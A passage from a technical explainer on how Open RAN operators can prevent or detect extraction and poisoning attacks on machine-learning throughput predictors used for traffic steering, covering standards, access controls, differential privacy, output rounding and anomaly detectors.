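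Even low transferability can be enough if the adversary can try again. If each false report that works on the copy had an independent 10% chance of working on the target, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. The attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, since a copy that is wrong about one false report is probably wrong about similar ones, and each failure gives the operator another chance to notice the attack. Still, most of the limits on exact recovery matter very little to an adversary who can keep trying, though they matter a great deal for a rival who wants to run the model in another city and for the claim by Dayaratne and colleagues that an adversary could infer details of the model's logic. An adversary can learn that overstating a cell's throughput attracts devices without learning how the predictor weighs throughput against load.

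## How can an operator prevent or detect the attack?

The O-RAN Alliance's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025) lists model extraction among the threats to Open RAN. Three entries cover the consequences of a stolen model: lost intellectual property, exposure of private data the model has learned, and further attacks developed using the copy. Two more describe how an attacker can extract the model, either by sending carefully chosen queries to learn its architecture and parameters or by measuring its energy use and response times to infer the types and order of its layers.

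The same document covers data poisoning at length, but as a way to change a model's behaviour. Its closest entry reverses the order of the attack in Poisoning for Extraction. The attacker first queries the database to learn about the algorithm, then uses that knowledge to choose more damaging poison. An operator would therefore find both parts of the attack in the document, but not their combination. The omission may not matter much, because a control that keeps out false records works whatever the attacker's purpose.

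Most of these entries are recent. The O-RAN Alliance (2025) added 39 threats to machine learning during 2024, and new security requirements followed. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, also publishes the Alliance's documents, but in older versions. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025) reproduces version 3, which has about a page on machine learning, whereas the Alliance had reached version 8 by February 2026. An operator who asks suppliers to meet the ETSI versions may miss the newer protections.

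### Controlling who can write

Dayaratne and colleagues assume weak database controls, under which a malicious xApp can read from and write to the SDL. The requirements ETSI published in June 2025 don't allow controls this weak. The near-real-time RIC must authenticate an xApp when it registers with the SDL and authorise its access to the databases. Each xApp receives a unique identity in a digital certificate and needs authorisation, limited to a specific scope, before it can send control requests to base stations.

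How much this helps depends on what the operator authorises. In the system that Dayaratne and colleagues describe, the predictor reads device measurements from one section of the SDL and cell measurements from another, both supplied by the monitoring xApp. The operator could let only the monitoring xApp write to those sections and give every other xApp its own section for results. The malicious xApp could then no longer alter the predictor's inputs, and legitimate xApps would lose little. But giving an xApp only the permissions it needs is a guideline in the ETSI edition, so a controller that checks every xApp's identity and then lets all of them write everywhere might still comply.

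According to the O-RAN Alliance (2026), its work in 2025 tightened these rules by strengthening the requirements for minimal permissions and adding expiry times for access decisions. Both changes are part of its zero-trust approach, under which no component is trusted merely because it is inside the network. A year earlier, the Alliance had found most components' requirements consistent with the "initial" stage, the second lowest of four in a US government model of zero trust.

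Software can fall short of its specification. Dayaratne and colleagues cite a demonstration by Hung and colleagues that the component managing connections to base stations used unencrypted HTTP, which allows eavesdropping and tampering. They also cite work showing that xApps accepted message-routing tables without checking who had sent them. A malicious xApp could use this second flaw to redirect other xApps' messages, even if its own database permissions were correct. Grottendieck, in *Security of xApps*, a set of slides on automated privilege checks, calls the specifications "not yet fully consistent regarding security".

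Certification may take a while to cover the near-real-time RIC. The O-RAN Alliance is setting up a security assurance programme with GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association. Its 2026 plans include assurance specifications for the radio unit, the distributed unit and the management layer, but don't mention the RIC. Until certification covers it, an operator would have to test the SDL's permissions itself, for instance by installing a harmless xApp that tries to overwrite another xApp's records.

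Access checks add delay to a control loop that must finish in 10 milliseconds to 1 second. An xApp can obtain its access token in advance, so the controller only verifies the token when a request arrives. If each check took 0.2 milliseconds and the predictor fetched 20 records one by one, the checks would still take 4 of the 10 milliseconds in the fastest loop. Fetching all 20 in one request would avoid most of this delay. *Securing 5G OpenRAN with a Scalable Authorization Framework for xApps* (2022) presents and benchmarks a system that handles authentication, authorisation and discovery for xApps. *Securing xApps in Open RAN* proposes a hierarchy that also monitors third-party applications while they run.

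The operator can add a second check that doesn't depend on permissions. When a measurement arrives from a base station, the platform computes a keyed fingerprint of it, and the predictor verifies the fingerprint before using the record. If an xApp has changed the stored load from 0.5 to 0.501, the fingerprint no longer matches. The check catches tiny probing changes as reliably as large ones and requires one short calculation per record.

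An adversary who can't get into the database would probably attack the source of the data instead. A malicious cell can sign a false report with a valid certificate, and the fingerprint would then protect the false value. For data arriving from base stations, the ETSI edition requires the controller to check that values are valid and don't arrive too fast. These checks stop absurd values and floods of messages, but an attacker looking for a decision boundary has little use for either. A load of 0.6 reported in place of 0.5 passes both checks.

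### Limiting what reaches training

An operator who trains from the SDL could instead train from the original base-station messages or the separate O1 data, which an xApp's changes to the SDL don't affect. Recording the provenance of each training example also lets the operator remove a source's data after discovering that the source was malicious. Neither measure slows the control loop if training happens elsewhere. Like write controls, these measures don't stop a cell or device from sending false data in the first place.

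For those sources, the operator can cap how much any one of them counts. Take the ridge regression from earlier, with $A = 100$ and $B = 200$, where one false record of $(5, 35)$ raised the coefficient from 2 to 3. If the operator gives that source a tenth of the normal weight, the coefficient becomes

$$\frac{200 + 0.1 \cdot 175}{100 + 0.1 \cdot 25} \approx 2.12 .$$

An adversary who knows the weight can still solve for $A$ if nothing else has changed. But if other new data shift the coefficient by up to 0.2, as in the earlier example, that shift can hide a change of 0.12. The adversary would naturally respond by using more sources, so a cap per device offers little protection against an xApp that can write records in any device's name. The operator therefore has to secure the provenance of records first.

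Robust fitting, such as repeatedly leaving out the points with the largest errors, works without identifying who sent each record. It works best against extreme records, so the adversary can respond with milder ones, but then has to observe their effects over more retrainings. Robust fitting also requires several fits instead of one. A model that trains overnight has time for this, but a predictor that refits for every request would have to do the extra fitting inside the control loop for each neighbouring cell.

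Differential privacy gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on recognising bad records. The operator adds randomness to training so that no single record can change the probability of any result by much. If $M$ is the training procedure, $D$ and $D'$ are two datasets that differ in one record, and $S$ is any set of possible results, then pure differential privacy requires

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] .$$

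With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one record changes the probability of any given forecast by a factor of at most 1.11, and ten poisoned records change it by a factor of at most $e^{10 \cdot 0.1} \approx 2.7$. A forecast that had a 10% probability without the poisoned records would have a probability between 3.7% and 27% with them. An adversary who started with even odds on whether its records had reached training could end up at most 73% sure.

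The ridge example shows how much this reduces accuracy. Suppose the operator limits the records so that each can move the coefficient by at most 0.01. A standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of $0.01/0.1 = 0.1$, which has a standard deviation of 0.14. Ten poisoned records can move the coefficient by at most 0.1, which is less than the typical noise. But the forecast at $x = 5$, which should be 10, is typically off by 0.7. An operator with ten times as much data could limit each record's effect to a tenth as much and would need only a tenth of the noise.

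The guarantee weakens each time the model is retrained on the same records. If the same ten records stay in the data for seven nightly retrainings, the bound on everything the adversary sees rises to $e^7$, or about 1,100. A source that sends a record every second sends 86,400 a day, so a per-record guarantee gives no useful protection for that source. The operator would have to protect all of one source's records together, which takes much more noise. A predictor that refits at every request is also poorly suited to this defense, because each forecast counts as another training run.

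Differential privacy does not stop an adversary from copying the finished model. It limits what retraining reveals about the records, but it allows the trained model itself to be revealed, and an adversary with access to the model's forecasts can query it like any other. For example, if the noise turns a coefficient of 2 into 2.14, the forecast at $x = 5$ is 10.7. The adversary divides by 5 and gets 2.14, the coefficient that the operator is using.

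The O-RAN Alliance includes differential privacy among its mandatory categories of protection for machine learning, but its summary doesn't specify a value of $\varepsilon$. The Alliance's *Data Privacy Preserving Techniques for O-RAN* (2025), a research report looking ahead to 6G, describes differential privacy as one of several maturing techniques, along with methods for computing on encrypted data. Few operators probably train their steering models with differential privacy today.

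Adversarial training, another mandatory category of defense, could make extraction easier. The operator trains the model on deliberately perturbed inputs so that slightly falsified measurements no longer change its decisions. Aizikovich and colleagues report that earlier work used this to make learned steering policies more robust to false device measurements. But Khaled, Nicolescu and de Magalhães found in *Careful What You Wish For* (2022) that adversarially trained image classifiers were easier to extract than ordinary ones. It is unknown whether this holds for a small throughput predictor. If it does, adversarial training may still be worthwhile if the operator mainly worries about false reports, because a copy is less useful for planning them when the target barely reacts to small changes.

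For handover and load balancing, ETSI's *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025) warns of perturbed inputs that trigger bad handovers and of poisoning that overloads chosen cells. It recommends robust training and combining several models, but it doesn't discuss extraction for these uses.

### Restricting what the adversary sees

An operator can make extraction harder by sending forecasts only in direct messages to the steering xApp, as the reference software does, and not copying them into the SDL for other xApps to read. If another xApp needs the forecasts, the operator can let it read only those and deny it permission to change measurements. The adversary then needs either two cooperating xApps, one to change measurements and one to read forecasts, or a flaw in the messaging.

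The operator could also round the forecasts, but the adversary can work around rounding. With the two-input predictor $T = 20 + 1.5s - 30l$ at a load of 0.5, forecasts rounded to the nearest 5 megabits per second change at 11.67 dB and again at 15 dB. An adversary who finds both points by bisection learns that an increase of 3.33 dB raises the forecast by 5 megabits per second, which gives the coefficient of 1.5. This takes perhaps 15 more probes than it would with exact forecasts.

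Rounding can harm the steering itself. Suppose the serving cell's forecast is 22.4 and the best neighbour's is 22.6. With a policy threshold of 5%, the device should stay. But if the forecasts are rounded to 20 and 25, the device moves for a gain of only 0.2. The operator can avoid this by rounding only the copies that other applications see and sending exact values to the steering xApp.

Response times can also leak information, and the O-RAN Alliance now requires measures to disguise a model's energy use and latency. The simplest measure is to make every answer take as long as the slowest one. If most forecasts take 5 milliseconds and a few take 40, all of them would then take 40. That is fast enough for a loop that runs once a second, but too slow for one that runs every 10 milliseconds. An adversary might still find any remaining differences by averaging over many requests.

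An operator cannot hide handovers by restricting the model's outputs. If it withholds forecasts, the adversary can still use the handovers as hard labels. Exact extraction is much harder with only hard labels, but the adversary can still train a rough substitute.

The Alliance's list of required protections also includes explainable models, but explanations can help an adversary by showing which inputs mattered for a decision. The operator should restrict access to them as it does to the model's other outputs. Ensembles, which combine several models, are on the list too, but if the controller averages their forecasts, the adversary can copy the average.

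### Noticing repeated probes

Aizikovich and colleagues built a detector called MARRS to protect traffic steering against malicious cells. It uses LSTM autoencoders, which compress each report and then reconstruct it. Because they train only on genuine reports, they tend to reconstruct false ones badly.

MARRS works in two stages. Each cell has a first autoencoder that compresses features of its own reports and those of its devices. MARRS then combines this compressed description with those from all the other cells, and a second autoencoder uses the combination to reconstruct the cell's original features. If the reconstruction differs from the original features by more than a set threshold, MARRS classifies the report as untrusted. The second stage lets it detect a report that would be normal on its own but doesn't fit the neighbours' reports, such as a report of a traffic surge when every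 surrounding cell has little traffic.

In the researchers' simulations, MARRS had an accuracy of 99.2% and an F1 score of 0.978. If both figures describe the same test samples, and the F1 score is for the malicious ones, roughly 18% of the samples were malicious and at most about 1% of the honest ones caused a false alarm. Malicious reports would be much rarer in a real network. If 1 report in 10,000 is malicious and 0.5% of honest reports raise an alarm, the operator gets about 50 false alarms for each malicious report.

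The tests also used false reports meant to attract devices, which have to be large enough to change a steering decision. An adversary who is only probing can make much smaller changes. Suppose a cell's reported throughput normally varies with a standard deviation of 10 megabits per second, and the adversary randomly adds or subtracts 1 megabit per second from each report with equal probability. If the forecasts follow the reports closely, those made after additions and those made after subtractions will differ on average by a fifth of a standard deviation. As in the earlier randomised test, 784 reports are enough to detect this difference, which takes about 13 minutes at one report a second.

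The operator doesn't know how the coin landed. The average report is unchanged, and the variance rises only from 100 to 101, or 1%. With the same error rates as the adversary, and assuming that the operator knows the normal variance exactly, the number of reports needed to notice this is about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.01^2} \approx 157{,}000 ,$$

or almost two days' worth. Ordinary changes in traffic would hide such a small rise long before then.

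Information from other cells narrows this gap. If their reports let the detector predict 90% of the variance, the adversary's changes raise the unexplained part from 10 to 11, and the operator needs only about 1,570 reports to detect them. A design like MARRS could therefore help against probing if it adds up small deviations over time. A threshold applied to each report separately would miss nearly all of these changes. The adversary can make its changes even smaller, but it then needs many more reports.

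The operator can run detection alongside the control loop rather than inside it, let the first few suspicious reports affect steering, and respond after seconds or minutes. That would be too late to prevent one bad handover, but soon enough to interrupt an extraction that needs hundreds of probes.

Detectors designed for online prediction services are poorly suited to this setting. FDINet, which Yao and colleagues proposed in 2023, examines each client's queries and compares the features they produce inside the model with those of the training data, because queries meant to extract a model tend to differ. In Open RAN, however, the predictor's only client is usually the steering xApp. The adversary changes the measurements instead of sending queries, and learns the results by reading the shared store or watching handovers, so the detector could flag only the steering xApp.

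The probes would also be hard to find among the other inputs. If the predictor makes 100 forecasts a second and the adversary influences one of them, a batch of queries is 99% genuine, and the other 1% may differ very little from genuine measurements. A malicious app that only records existing inputs and decisions, as in the experiments of Gajjar and colleagues, produces no unusual inputs.

The operator could search the access logs for an xApp that changes a device's record and soon afterwards reads that device's forecast or serving cell. If an xApp does this hundreds of times, it may be testing how the model responds. Under the ETSI requirements, reading and modifying data are already events for security logs. The search would cause false alarms, because a legitimate power-saving application also changes something and then checks the effect. An adversary could also avoid detection by waiting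 longer before reading or by dividing the work between two xApps. Limits on how often records can be changed are harder to get around, because at one change an hour, 784 probes take 33 days.

Frequent retraining, which the Alliance's list calls "model agility", can make such a slow extraction pointless. If the model changes every night, an adversary who probes for 33 days collects answers from 33 different models. But each retraining also lets an adversary whose records reach the training set compare the model before and after. An operator who retrains more often should therefore control the training data more strictly.

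An operator can act on uncertain alarms if the response does little harm. It could switch a suspicious cell to the conventional signal-strength rule for an hour. During that time, an attacker could learn nothing about that cell from the learned model. In the simulation by Wadud and colleagues, the conventional rule gave about the same throughput as their learned policy but caused more handovers. A false alarm would therefore mean slightly worse steering in one cell for an hour.
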